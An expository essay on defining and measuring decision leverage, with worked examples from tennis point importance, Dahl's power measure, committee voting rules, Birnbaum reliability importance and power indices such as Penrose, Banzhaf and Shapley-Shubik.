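# Identifying the most consequential decision-maker: how to define, measure and safeguard decision leverage

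## What it means to be the most consequential decision-maker

The most consequential decision-maker at a given moment is the agent whose next decision makes the largest difference to some outcome. The agent may be a person, a committee, a firm or a piece of software, and the outcome may be anything from the result of a tennis game to the outbreak of a war. Several fields study this question under different names. Historians debate whether single individuals ever change the course of events, game theorists calculate voters' influence from the voting rules, economists estimate how much a change of leader affects a country or a firm, and engineers search recordings of AI agents for the one action that made a task fail.

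Someone who asserts that everything hangs on one agent's choice may have any of three claims in mind, and they differ a good deal in strength:

1. Some decisions matter more than others because of where the decision-maker stands in the chain of causes.
2. At any given moment, one agent's next decision matters more than anyone else's.
3. Somebody can identify that agent early enough to act on the knowledge.

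The claim about position is almost undeniable, and a tennis score is enough to establish it. The claim that a single agent comes top is less certain. Any finite list of numbers has a largest entry, but several agents may share it. For example, if a plan needs the consent of all seven members of a board, all seven may have the same influence over it. Identifying the top agent is harder still, because an agent may hold the top place for ten minutes and the evidence for it may take decades to come out.

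### The basic terms

An agent's *decision leverage* over a stated outcome at a given moment is the difference between the highest and lowest expected values of that outcome across the agent's available options. (An expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.) Suppose a minister can sign an order or leave it unsigned, and the chance of war is 30% if she signs and 10% if she does not. Her leverage over the outbreak of war is 20 percentage points. If the law required her to sign, her leverage would be zero, no matter how serious the order was.

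Leverage therefore needs both a choice and consequences. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agency in causal terms, treat these as separate properties. In one of their examples, Mr Jones can turn on his garden sprinkler or leave it off. He could decide either way, even if a neighbour could predict his choice, and his choice affects how green the grass becomes. If the sprinkler breaks, he loses his agency over the lawn but can still walk around the garden. Influence also varies with position. In another of their examples, a language model's influence depends heavily on whether only its developers use it or millions of people do, through a public interface.

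Leverage is a comparison between *interventions*. An intervention sets one decision to a chosen value and lets everything after it run its course. Merely observing the decision that somebody made can mislead. Mr Jones waters his lawn when the grass needs it, so a neighbour who kept a diary might find that the sprinkler runs on the days when the lawn is brownest, and conclude that water harms grass. Setting the sprinkler to "on", regardless of what Mr Jones would have chosen, would show the opposite. Anyone who studies leaders can make the same mistake. Boards tend to dismiss chief executives in bad years, so a bare comparison of years with and without a dismissal will make dismissals look worse than they are.

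A decision is *pivotal* if the outcome would have been different had it gone the other way, with all other decisions held fixed. When a committee of five approves a proposal by three votes to two, each of the three supporters is pivotal. When it approves by five to zero, nobody is, because the outcome is overdetermined, meaning it has more causes than it needs. A vote is either pivotal or not, depending on how the others voted, whereas leverage comes in degrees and one can assess it before the vote. For example, a member who thinks there is a 30% chance that her four colleagues will split evenly has a leverage of 0.3 over the result.

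People easily confuse leverage with other kinds of importance, most obviously rank. After a general gives an order but before a radio operator transmits it, the next decision that matters may be the operator's, even though the general outranks the operator. Stories from the Cuban missile crisis in which a submarine officer counts for more than an admiral are claims of this kind.

Moral responsibility also differs from leverage. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) imagines a person in 1910 who could foresee Hitler's crimes and had a chance to steer him away from a political career, but chose not to. MacAskill counts this person as highly influential even though they changed nothing, because influence depends on what they could have done. They would also deserve a good deal of blame. An acquaintance who had the same opportunity but knew nothing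 of the future would face choices with just as large an effect, but would deserve much less blame.

### Position alone: the tennis example

To show that position creates leverage without any help from skill or character, it is useful to have a case in which the same person faces the same task over and over and only the position changes. Tennis supplies one. In 1977 the statistician Carl Morris defined the importance of a point as the chance that the server wins the game if he wins the point, minus the chance that he wins the game if he loses it. Newton and Aslam (2006), in *Monte Carlo Tennis*, restate the definition and give the equations for calculating it. If P(a, b) is the server's chance of winning the game when he has *a* points and the receiver has *b*, then

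Importance(a, b) = P(a + 1, b) − P(a, b + 1).

A player wins a tennis game by taking at least four points with a lead of at least two. A player's first three points count as 15, 30 and 40, and the server's score comes first. A score of 40–40 is called "deuce". Suppose the server wins 60% of points, whatever the score.

The calculation starts at deuce. The server wins the next two points with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and loses both with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Otherwise the players take one each and are back at deuce. Writing D for the server's chance of winning the game from deuce,

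D = 0.36 + 0.48 × D, so D = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 0.692.

If the server wins the point at 30–40, he reaches deuce and has a 0.692 chance of winning the game. If he loses the point, he loses the game. The importance of the point is the difference between his chances of winning the game in the two cases, or about 0.69.

If the server wins the point at 40–0, he wins the game, so his chance of winning the game is 1. If he loses the point, the score is 40–15, and the receiver can win the game only by winning the next two points (0.16) and then winning from deuce (1 − 0.692 = 0.308). The probability of both is 0.16 × 0.308 ≈ 0.049. The server's chance at 40–15 is therefore 0.951, and the importance of the point at 40–0 is 1 − 0.951, or about 0.05.

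So the point at 30–40 matters about fourteen times as much as the point at 40–0. The same method gives the other scores:

| Score | Chance of the game if the server wins the point | Chance if he loses it | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 0.842 | 0.576 | 0.27 |
| 30–15 | 0.951 | 0.692 | 0.26 |
| 15–30 | 0.692 | 0.249 | 0.44 |
| 40–30 | 1 | 0.692 | 0.31 |
| 30–40 | 0.692 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 40–0 | 1 | 0.951 | 0.05 |

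People are rather bad at judging by intuition which moments matter most. Newton and Aslam report that some people in tennis think the first point is the most important, and that the points most often cited as crucial are probably 15–30 and 30–15. They calculate that 30–40 is the most important point and 40–0 the least, for any server who wins more than half of his points. If experienced players misjudge this, we should not expect cabinet members to judge well, unaided, which of their decisions matter most.

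Skill does affect how important a point is, and *Klaassen & Magnus's 22 Myths of Tennis* (2016) lists the belief that a given point is equally important to all players as a misconception. Pete Sampras won 73% of his service points when he won the 2002 US Open. At that rate, the importance of 30–40 rises to 0.88 and that of 40–0 falls below 0.01. But for any one server, the differences in importance between points come from the score.

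This assumes that the server's chance of winning a point stays roughly constant, which can be checked. *The most important points in grand slam singles tennis* covers 43 matches in which both players served at every score up to deuce, and in those matches the score had no statistically significant effect on the share of points the server won. A sample that small could miss a modest effect. In an analysis of 90,000 Wimbledon points, described by Newton and Aslam, Klaassen and Magnus found that servers have more trouble with important points, but judged the departure from a constant rate to be small. It seems safe to conclude that a point's importance comes almost entirely from its position in the score.

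Morris's measure can rank moments but not the two players, which limits its use in identifying the most consequential decision-maker. On the T (2016) reports Klaassen and Magnus's argument that a point is always equally important to the server and the receiver. This follows because whatever one player gains in the chance of winning the game, the other loses.

Leverage depends on a player's options as well as the importance of the point. A server can choose where and how hard to serve, but not whether he wins the point. If his best choice gives him a 65% chance of winning it and his worst a 55% chance, his leverage over the game is that ten-percentage-point difference multiplied by the importance of the point, or about 0.07 at 30–40 and 0.005 at 40–0. A receiver whose choices change the chance of winning the point by only two percentage points has a leverage of about 0.014 at 30–40, a fifth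 of the server's at the same score.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The American philosopher Sidney Hook drew a related distinction in *The Hero in History* (1943). Richard Rumbold's review in The Spectator, *Analysis of the Hero* (1945), describes Hook's categories. An *eventful* man, such as the emperor Constantine, has none of the attributes of a hero but has an influence that nobody would have had if he had not lived. An *event-making* man, such as Lenin, changes history because of his own qualities. Lenin overcame his party comrades' opposition to the October Revolution by force of conviction. Another category covers people with heroic attributes but little influence, such as Columbus, because somebody else would have reached America without him.

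Hook thus stood between those who attribute history to great individuals and those who attribute it to impersonal forces. He thought the February Revolution of 1917 was inevitable but the October Revolution depended on Lenin. When he reconsidered the question in 1978, he held that strong personalities are decisive under some conditions, while under others the main actors are almost interchangeable, which is the claim about position applied to politics.

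Hook's categories conflate whether a decision mattered with whether it mattered that this particular person made it, and the two need separate tests. Columbus may have had great leverage over whether a Spanish fleet reached America in 1492 but very little over whether Europeans ever got there. Rumbold also complained that Hook left out thinkers such as Rousseau and Marx, which seems a fair criticism of a theory of greatness. Decision leverage deliberately leaves out most of what they did because it concerns the next decision, and a writer may transform a century without much ever depending on what he does next.

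MacAskill's concept is closer in form. It came from the practical question of whether people who want to improve the long-run future should spend their money now or invest it for later. In his 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he calls one time more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources, to be spent on direct work, to an altruist with long-term concerns living at the first time than to one living at the second. The 2020 paper defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time.

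MacAskill's measure ranks times rather than agents. He noted that a rural farmer in the Central African Republic has no access to the opportunities that might make the present influential, and suggested ranking "person-times" instead. Even so, his measure differs from decision leverage. It concerns the good that one can do with an extra unit of resources, whereas leverage includes the harm that an agent could do with the powers it already has. His measure also depends on what the agent understands. MacAskill describes a hunter-gatherer who could shape the whole human future but has no way of knowing it, and calls that moment "pivotal" (not in the voting sense defined above) but not influential. The hunter-gatherer still has enormous decision leverage. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's definition leaves important ambiguities unresolved, and also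 disputes his two arguments against thinking our own era uniquely influential.

One of those arguments bears on identification. MacAskill reasons that if a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior probability that you are among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Flawed reasoning is a much more likely explanation for the belief. The argument is still strong against picking one person out of eight billion because of a plausible story, but it is weaker when there are few candidates. If three officers each hold a key, the starting probability for any one of them is a third, and ordinary evidence can settle the matter.

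### Why safety depends on the answer

Checks take time and money, so an organisation cannot require a second signature on everything. If leverage varies by a factor of fourteen within a single game of tennis, spreading checks evenly, or by seniority, will put many of them where they do little. Knowing where leverage is highest also helps an organisation decide whom to inform. The hunter-gatherer's problem was ignorance, and an official who does not realise that her routine approval is the last barrier before something irreversible is in much the same position. Telling her takes almost no effort. But an attacker can do the same calculation, and bribery, deception or threats achieve the most for the effort where leverage is highest, so an accurate list of the people with the most leverage is dangerous to publish.

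If several agents tie for first place, guarding one leaves the others exposed, and it may be better to change the rule that turns their choices into an outcome. If one agent ranks first but nobody can identify it in time, protection has to cover every position that might come to matter. There may be little time to act, because importance can change quickly. In tennis, two lost points take a server from 30–15, where the next point has an importance of 0.26, to 30–40, where it has an importance of 0.69, so a safeguard assigned at 30–15 will protect the wrong point.

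## Stating the question: outcome, time span, options and comparison

The rules of tennis define what counts as winning, when the game ends and which moves each player can make. Outside sport, anyone who wants to measure leverage first has to choose the outcome, the time span and the options available to each agent, and different choices can change which agent ranks highest.

In symbols, the leverage of agent *i* at time *t* is

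Leverage(i, t) = max E[Y | do(a)] − min E[Y | do(a)],

where *a* ranges over the options that *i* has at *t*. Y is the outcome, expressed as a number, and E stands for its expected value. The notation do(a) stands for the intervention that sets *i*'s decision to *a*. If the outcome is an event, Y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, so its expected value is simply its probability.

Suppose an official at a safety regulator has to decide whether a chemical plant may restart after a fault. The outcome is a toxic leak within a year. The chance of a leak is 0.30 if she approves the restart and 0.05 if she rejects it, since the full tanks could still leak. Her leverage is the difference, 0.25. Adding the option of a restart at half capacity, with a 0.15 chance of a leak, would not change her leverage, because it depends only on the best and worst options.

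### Where the formula comes from

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, defined power as a difference between two probabilities. A man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep right has no power over them, even though they all keep right, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who diverts the traffic does have power. Dahl measured A's power over B as

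M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ is the probability of the same response if A does not act. If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes after the president appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance without the appeal, the president's power in this respect is 0.3. Dahl put his own power over the holiday reading of a student called Jones at 0.98, because a threat to fail him would raise the chance that he read a certain book from 1% to 99%.

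Dahl's basic measure compares acting with not acting. He came closer to leverage when he considered a senator who might work for a bill, work against it or do nothing. Suppose the bill has a 70% chance of passing if she works for it, 50% if she does nothing and 40% if she works against it. Her power is 0.2 in support and 0.1 in opposition. The sum is 0.3, the difference between 70% and 40%. The 50% cancels out, which is useful because people can argue at length about what "doing nothing" would have meant.

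Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared Dahl's definition with four others. One of these, by the sociologist Georg Karlsson, already defined one person's power over another as the highest reward the first can bring about for the second minus the lowest. Riker also imagined three participants who have equal chances to influence a result but no influence over one another. Dahl's and Karlsson's measures both give zero for every pair, whereas an index calculated from the voting rules gives each participant a third. So a definition of leverage has to refer to the outcome, not to other people's behaviour, because a decision can matter a lot without changing what anybody else does.

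The measure closest to decision leverage comes from work on responsibility for climate change. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (Hiller and Heitzig, 2021) represents a situation as a tree of decisions and chance events. A "scenario" specifies what everyone else would do at each point in the tree and how any other uncertainty without known probabilities is resolved. An agent's influence in a scenario is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities of the harmful outcome that its strategies can produce. Hiller and Heitzig then take the largest such difference across all scenarios.

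Hiller and Heitzig refuse to attach probabilities to other people's actions because every soldier in a firing squad could then excuse himself by saying that someone else would almost certainly have shot the prisoner. This is a good reason when assigning blame, but it works less well for finding the agent on whom most depends. The committee member with a 30% chance of casting the deciding vote has an influence of 1 in their sense, not 0.3, because in some scenario her colleagues do split evenly. Every member of every majority committee likewise has an influence of 1 over its decisions, so the measure can't be used to rank them.

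The two measures also differ when an agent does not know which of its options is dangerous. In another of Hiller and Heitzig's examples, humanity has to decide whether to heat the planet without knowing whether an ice age is coming. Heating prevents a catastrophe if an ice age is coming and causes a catastrophe if it isn't. Humanity's influence is 1, since in either case its choice determines whether a catastrophe happens. But if the chance of an ice age is 50%, both options carry a 50% risk of catastrophe and leverage is zero. Leverage rises to 0.8 if humanity learns from a forecast that the chance is 90%. Leverage therefore always depends on somebody's information, and an analyst who knows more than the decision-maker may calculate a different figure.

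### The outcome and the time span

The question of who is most influential needs to specify an outcome, because changing the outcome can reverse a ranking. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence over Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. Warren Magnuson tied for first on foreign policy but came in the bottom third on tax and economic policy. Harry Byrd was near the top on tax and in the bottom third on foreign policy.

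These rankings should be read with some caution because the study used the senators' votes as a substitute for what they did before each vote, which nobody had recorded. Dahl pointed out that a "chameleon" who always guessed how the majority would vote, and voted the same way, would rank highest while influencing nobody. He had deliberately avoided equating power with cause, and his formula uses ordinary conditional probabilities, which one can calculate from a record of votes. The do(a) in the formula for leverage excludes the chameleon, because making him vote the other way would not change the majority's position.

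Dahl doubted that a single scale could cover unlike outcomes. He could bring ten students to a Friday examination with near certainty, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought the question of who had more power had no answer. A common unit can sometimes help, but the ranking then depends on which unit is chosen. Suppose one engineer's decision changes the chance of a leak that would kill ten people by 0.25, and another's changes the chance of a dam failure that would kill 5,000 by 0.01. The first engineer has more leverage over whether an accident happens, but the second has twenty times as much when leverage is measured in expected deaths (50 against 2.5).

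The time span matters because other people may later repair or repeat what a decision changed. If the plant's owners can reapply every six months and will eventually find an official who approves, the official deciding now has a good deal of leverage over a leak this year but much less over a leak in the next twenty years. Delay reduces leverage only through what happens in the meantime, such as a pollutant breaking down or a bomb squad finding a bomb. Hiller and Heitzig therefore apply no discount for delay itself. In their example, someone who plants a bomb with a fifty-year timer has caused the explosion as surely as if it had gone off the same day.

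### Which options count

Nearly everybody could do something terrible, so if every physically possible act counts as an option, a list of the people with the most leverage over deaths in a city this afternoon would consist largely of bus drivers, crane operators and anaesthetists. Counting only likely acts removes them, but it also removes an honest scientist with sole access to a store of smallpox virus, because she will almost certainly leave it in the freezer.

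Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Measuring Influence in Avoiding Undesired Future*, avoid the problem by dropping the worst option from the comparison. They start from a warning that something bad is about to happen and ask what is worth changing. Their "influence power" is the chance of avoiding the bad outcome after the best available change, minus the chance if things take their natural course. The scientist with the smallpox virus has almost no influence power over an outbreak, because the natural course is already the best one. The measure is sensible for someone looking for improvements, but it would give little reason to guard the freezer.

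The right set of options seems to depend on the purpose. Someone protecting a position should count everything it enables its holder to do, including what the holder would do only if threatened or deceived. Someone forecasting events should concentrate on the options the holder might realistically take. Both should include doing nothing, which Hiller and Heitzig treat as an option like any other.

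The result also depends on whether an option is a single act or a whole plan. Hiller and Heitzig describe a bystander who can rescue a drowning stranger at once or hesitate, in which case the stranger may drown before a second chance comes. They give the bystander full influence from the start, because he could ensure the death by passing up both chances. Decision leverage concerns only the next decision, so it depends on what he would do later. If there is a 20% chance that the stranger drowns during the delay, and the bystander would certainly attempt a successful rescue at the second chance, his leverage now is 0.2. If he would certainly walk away then, it is 1. The calculation treats his later self as another person whose behaviour he has to predict.

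### Whether other people respond

An intervention lets other people react, unlike the test for a pivotal vote, and their reactions can account for most of a decision's effect or cancel it.

In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, an early choice raises the chance of success from 18% to 82% if nobody interferes afterwards. But if a later decision-maker can reset an intermediate step to its best value, the chance is 90% whatever the early choice was. In another example, an early choice matters only because of a later one. A doctor can order a skin test before deciding whether to inject a drug. Half of the patients have a gene that makes them allergic to the drug, and the test itself cures nobody. Without a test result, the doctor's best policy is to inject everyone, and 50% recover. With a result, the doctor can withhold the drug from patients who react, and 68% recover. Ordering the test therefore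 has a leverage of 0.18 if the doctor acts on the result, and zero if the doctor ignores it.

It can be useful to know how much of an effect passes through a particular person. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, study this in a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system recommends one of eight treatments at each round, and a clinician can override it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C, the patient died, and treatment E would have led to recovery. E may be better medicine. But it may also be that the recommendation of E would have alarmed the clinician into stepping in with something that worked. The calculation that separates these possibilities has three stages:

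1. Set the AI's recommendation to E, let everyone respond naturally, and note what the clinician does from then on.
2. Take the AI's recommendations, including C, from the run that actually occurred.
3. Run the case again with the AI's actual recommendations and the clinician's actions from stage 1. The resulting change in the chance of recovery is the effect that passes through the clinician.

The effect through the clinician was often large. In one set of simulations, the clinician's trust in the AI was fairly high, at 0.6, where higher values mean fewer overrides. Among the alternative AI recommendations that would have raised the chance of success by more than 0.8, close to 40% also had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. The simulations involved no real clinicians or patients, so this figure only illustrates what can happen. The method also needs an assumption about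 how chance enters the model. Without one, even experimental data could not determine the effect. When Triantafyllou and colleagues deliberately used a wrong assumption in a simpler simulation, the errors were sometimes large.

The AI's leverage includes both parts of the effect, since the patient recovers either way. Separating the two parts matters when choosing a remedy, because a better recommendation system will do little if the benefit comes from prompting the clinician to take over.

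### Whether a committee is one agent

For Dahl, an actor could be an individual, a group, an office or a whole government. Hiller and Heitzig go further and count any set of agents as a group, even if its members cannot communicate. A group can do everything its members can do and usually more, so a larger group never has less influence than a smaller one inside it. A ranking that includes groups of every size will therefore always put the group of all agents first.

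The members' figures do not add up to the group's either. Suppose a committee of five decides on the chemical plant by majority vote and, as a body, has a leverage of 0.25 over the leak. If all five are certain to vote for approval, no single member has any leverage. If each member instead faces a 30% chance that the other four split evenly, each has a leverage of 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, and the five figures sum to 0.375, more than the committee's 0.25. Dividing a committee's leverage by the number of seats is therefore a mistake, as is comparing one member of a committee with the whole of another, so a ranking should list either bodies or individuals.

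### The seat and the person

The official's leverage of 0.25 is a *seat effect*, which is how much the outcome depends on which option the holder of the position chooses. A newspaper that calls her the most important woman in the chemical industry is probably describing a *person effect* instead, which is how much the outcome depends on her being the one who chooses. Measuring it requires comparing her with her likely replacement.

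Suppose she approves 80% of such requests and her likely successor would approve 70%. With her in the post, the chance of a leak is

0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25.

With the successor it is

0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.225.

The person effect is 0.025, a tenth of the seat effect, because the two officials would usually make the same choice. Studies of what happens after a leader's sudden death estimate something close to the person effect, so an office could be very powerful even if the estimated effect is small.

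But equal approval rates can conceal a large person effect. Suppose half of the plants are sound and half are unsound. Approving a sound plant leaves the chance of a leak at 0.05, while approving an unsound one raises it to 0.55. The averages are still 0.30 for approval and 0.05 for rejection. One official approves only the sound plants and another only the unsound ones. Both approve 50% of requests, but the average chance of a leak is 0.05 under the first official and 0.30 under the second. Estimating a person effect therefore requires knowing which cases each candidate would approve, as well as how many.

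If a board now reviews every decision a month later and undoes 80% of the difference between approval and rejection, the chance of a leak after an approval falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and the seat effect falls from 0.25 to 0.05. With the original approval rates of 80% and 70%, the person effect falls to 0.005. The official keeps the same title and signs the same form, but most of her leverage has moved to the board. It will return to her if the board stops reading the files, so the low figure for her position depends on the board continuing to check her work.

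### Leverage and empowerment

Researchers in artificial life have a measure of control, called empowerment, that resembles leverage but can rank agents very differently. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a general quantity that any animal or robot could try to increase, without a designer having to specify a goal. An agent's empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that it could transmit through a sequence of actions to its own sensors some steps later. In the simplest case, where every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart, so two actions with the same result count as one.

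Someone who can paint a room in any of four equally good colours can bring about four distinguishable futures, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, but she has zero leverage over how good the room is to live in. The official at the safety regulator has leverage but little empowerment. She chooses between a 0.30 and a 0.05 chance of a leak, and if she perceives only whether a leak occurs, her empowerment is only about 0.09 bits, because either choice will usually be followed by no leak.

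Empowerment leaves out values by design. Klyubin and colleagues note that an agent that can produce a flash of light in the dark gains empowerment if it can see the flash, whether or not the flash is useful. Empowerment also leaves out effects the agent never perceives. If an official's decisions harm people in another country and the official never hears about it, that harm adds nothing to the official's empowerment. These omissions make sense for a robot learning to control its body, but they make empowerment a poor guide to whose decision matters most. It may still help to identify agents that have kept many options open.

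### A checklist before ranking anyone

A claim that one agent has the most leverage needs an answer to each of these questions. The answers for the chemical plant are in brackets.

1. What is the outcome, and in what unit? (The probability of a toxic leak.)
2. By when? (Within a year of the decision.)
3. At what moment do the candidates stand, and are they individuals or bodies? (The day the request arrives; individual officials.)
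4. Which options does each candidate have? (Approve or reject, whether or not she is likely to.)
5. How will other people respond, and on whose information do the probabilities rest? (The board reviews the decision after a month and undoes 80% of the difference; the regulator's own estimates.)
6. What is the comparison? (The best option against the worst for the seat, or the holder against her likely successor for the person.)

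## Calculating influence when the decision rule is known

When several people decide together under a written rule, anyone can calculate how much the result depends on each of them. The rule determines which combinations of votes produce which outcome. The calculation also needs an estimate of how each person is likely to vote, and the standard measures differ mainly in where that estimate comes from.

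### Three officers and a launch

Suppose three officers, Ames, Boyd and Cole, have to decide whether to launch a missile. They answer yes or no in private and at the same moment. An observer who knows them well thinks Ames has a 0.9 chance of saying yes, Boyd 0.5 and Cole 0.1. She also thinks their answers are independent, so learning one answer would not change her estimates for the others.

An officer's leverage is the chance of a launch if she says yes minus the chance if she says no. Under the rules considered here, an extra yes can never prevent a launch, so this difference is also the chance that she is pivotal.

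If the rule is unanimity, an officer is pivotal only when both of the others say yes:

- Ames: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05
- Boyd: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- Cole: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

Under majority rule, an officer is pivotal when the other two disagree, which can happen in two ways:

- Ames: (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.50
- Boyd: (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82
- Cole: (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.50

If any one officer can launch alone, an officer is pivotal only when both of the others say no:

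- Ames: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- Boyd: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- Cole: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

| | Chance of a yes | Leverage under unanimity | Leverage under majority | Leverage if any one can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.50 | **0.45** |
| Boyd | 0.5 | 0.09 | **0.82** | 0.09 |
| Cole | 0.1 | **0.45** | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a launch | | 0.045 | 0.50 | 0.955 |

The officers and their inclinations are the same in every column. Changing the rule alone moves the top place from Cole, the least willing, to Boyd and then to Ames, the most willing. (The chance of a launch changes even more, so nobody should choose between these rules without also looking at how often each would launch in error.)

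An officer's leverage doesn't depend on her own probability of saying yes. Under unanimity, Cole has the most leverage, 0.45, because Ames and Boyd are the pair most likely to both say yes. Her leverage would be the same if she were certain to refuse, so it can be a mistake to stop watching someone who would "never" say yes.

Two of these patterns hold for any three different probabilities between 0 and 1. The least willing officer always has the most influence under unanimity, and the most willing officer always does where any one can act. Under majority rule, who leads depends on the probabilities. Boyd leads here because Ames and Cole lean opposite ways and will usually cancel each other out. If the three probabilities were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the most willing officer would lead with 0.38, ahead of 0.34 and 0.26, because her two colleagues are the hardest to predict and so the most likely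 to disagree with each other. So the popular idea that power lies with the voter in the middle is only sometimes true, even in a committee of three.

Leverage also changes as answers come in. Suppose the decision requires unanimity and the officers answer aloud, with Ames first. If she says yes, Cole's leverage rises from 0.45 to 0.5, and if Boyd then says yes, it rises to 1. If Ames says no, Boyd's and Cole's leverage drops to zero.

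All of this assumes that the three officers really decide, and that nobody else can launch the missile or tell them how to answer.

### The same measure in engineering

Engineers reached the same quantity by asking which part of a machine most affects whether the machine works. The mathematician Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed an answer in 1969. Let pᵢ be the chance that component *i* works, and h the chance that the whole system works. Birnbaum's importance measure is the rate at which h rises as component *i* becomes more reliable:

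Iᵢ = ∂h/∂pᵢ = h(with pᵢ = 1) − h(with pᵢ = 0).

*A measure of the importance of roads based on topography and traffic intensity* (2021) restates Birnbaum's derivation and shows that this equals the chance that the other components are in a state where component *i* determines whether the system works. For a committee, this is the chance that a given member is pivotal.

The officers make this easy to check. If their probabilities are a, b and c, the chance of a launch under majority rule is

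h = ab + ac + bc − 2abc.

The rate of change with respect to b is a + c − 2ac. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.1, this is 0.82, which is Boyd's leverage. Unanimity corresponds to components in series, like the links of a chain, where the weakest link has the highest importance. A rule that lets any one member act corresponds to components in parallel, like back-up generators, where the most reliable component has the highest importance.

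Engineers also distinguish a component's importance from the gain available by perfecting it, which they call its improvement potential. This is (1 − pᵢ) × Iᵢ, since a component that already works 90% of the time has only another 10% to gain. Applied to the officers, it describes someone who wants the launch to go ahead and can win over one of them. Under majority rule the calculation is:

- Ames: 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05
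- Boyd: 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41
- Cole: 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45

Boyd has the most leverage, but an attacker would achieve slightly more by turning Cole, who is initially less likely to vote yes. Tao and colleagues' "influence power" likewise compares the best available change with the natural course of events. A list of positions to guard should therefore include both officers, and their order depends on whether the concern is someone pushing the committee in one particular direction or in either.

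The formula requires independent components, as Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, explains. Miziuła and Navarro, in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components*, point out that definitions which agree for independent components turn into different concepts when the components depend on one another. The same happens in committees. Suppose Boyd now waits to hear Ames's answer and always copies it, while Cole still answers independently. Under majority rule there are three ways to calculate each officer's influence:

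| Method | Ames | Boyd | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the other two disagree | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Observed launch rate after her yes, minus the rate after her no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of a launch if her answer is set to yes, minus the chance if it is set to no | 1 | 0.82 | 0 |

Only the last row measures decision leverage, and it is the only row that separates Ames from Boyd. If somebody forces Ames to say no, Boyd also says no and the launch is off. If somebody forces Boyd to say no after Ames has said yes, Cole can still supply the second vote. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) defines a voter's power as the difference between two conditional probabilities, as in the second row. This works when votes are independent, but otherwise it gives a follower credit for the votes of the person she follows, which is why Dahl's chameleon looked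 powerful.

### Power indices

A power index can be calculated from the decision rule alone. This makes it useful to people writing a constitution, who cannot estimate how each member will vote because they don't know who the members will be or what they will vote on.

The psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose published the first systematic one in 1946. His measure, usually written ψ, treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as though each member tossed a fair coin. For a member of a body of n voters,

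ψ = (combinations of the others' votes in which the member is pivotal) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

Several people later reinvented the idea without knowing of Penrose, beginning with the American lawyer John Banzhaf in 1965 (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003, *A Priori Voting Power*). Banzhaf cared only about voters' relative power, so the *Banzhaf index* divides each member's ψ by the total for all members, which makes the figures add up to 1.

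The main example is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community in 1958. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes, a rule that applied until 1973. Working through the combinations gives ψ = 5/16 for each of the large countries, 3/16 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and zero for Luxembourg. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries' votes for a proposal totaled 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

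The measure can be interpreted as how much it is worth paying to control a country's votes. Suppose someone will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and knows the voting rule but nothing about the ministers. It would be worth paying up to £312,500 to cast France's votes and up to £187,500 to cast Belgium's, but nothing for Luxembourg's.

Dividing by the total hides changes in absolute influence. When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, Ireland's Banzhaf index rose even though its ψ fell, because most of the other members lost more than Ireland did. ψ is therefore the better measure for comparing two rules.

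The economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. Imagine the members joining the yes side one at a time, in a random order. The *Shapley-Shubik index* of a member is the share of all possible orders in which she is the one whose arrival first makes the yes side large enough to win. In symbols,

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!,

where the sum covers every group S of other members that loses without *i* and wins with her. These figures also add up to 1.

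The three officers must tie on both indices under every rule, because the rules treat their seats alike and the indices are calculated only from the rules. Each officer has a ψ of 1/4 under unanimity, 1/2 under majority and 1/4 if any one can act. The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices are both 1/3 for each officer in all three cases.

The indices can disagree widely when members' voting rights differ. A United Nations Security Council resolution needs votes from nine of the fifteen members, including all five permanent ones (leaving abstentions aside). A permanent member is pivotal in 848 of the 16,384 combinations of the others' votes, and a non-permanent member in 84. On Penrose's measure, a permanent member therefore has about ten times as much influence. On the Shapley-Shubik index, a permanent member scores 0.196 and a non-permanent member 0.0019, a ratio of about 105.

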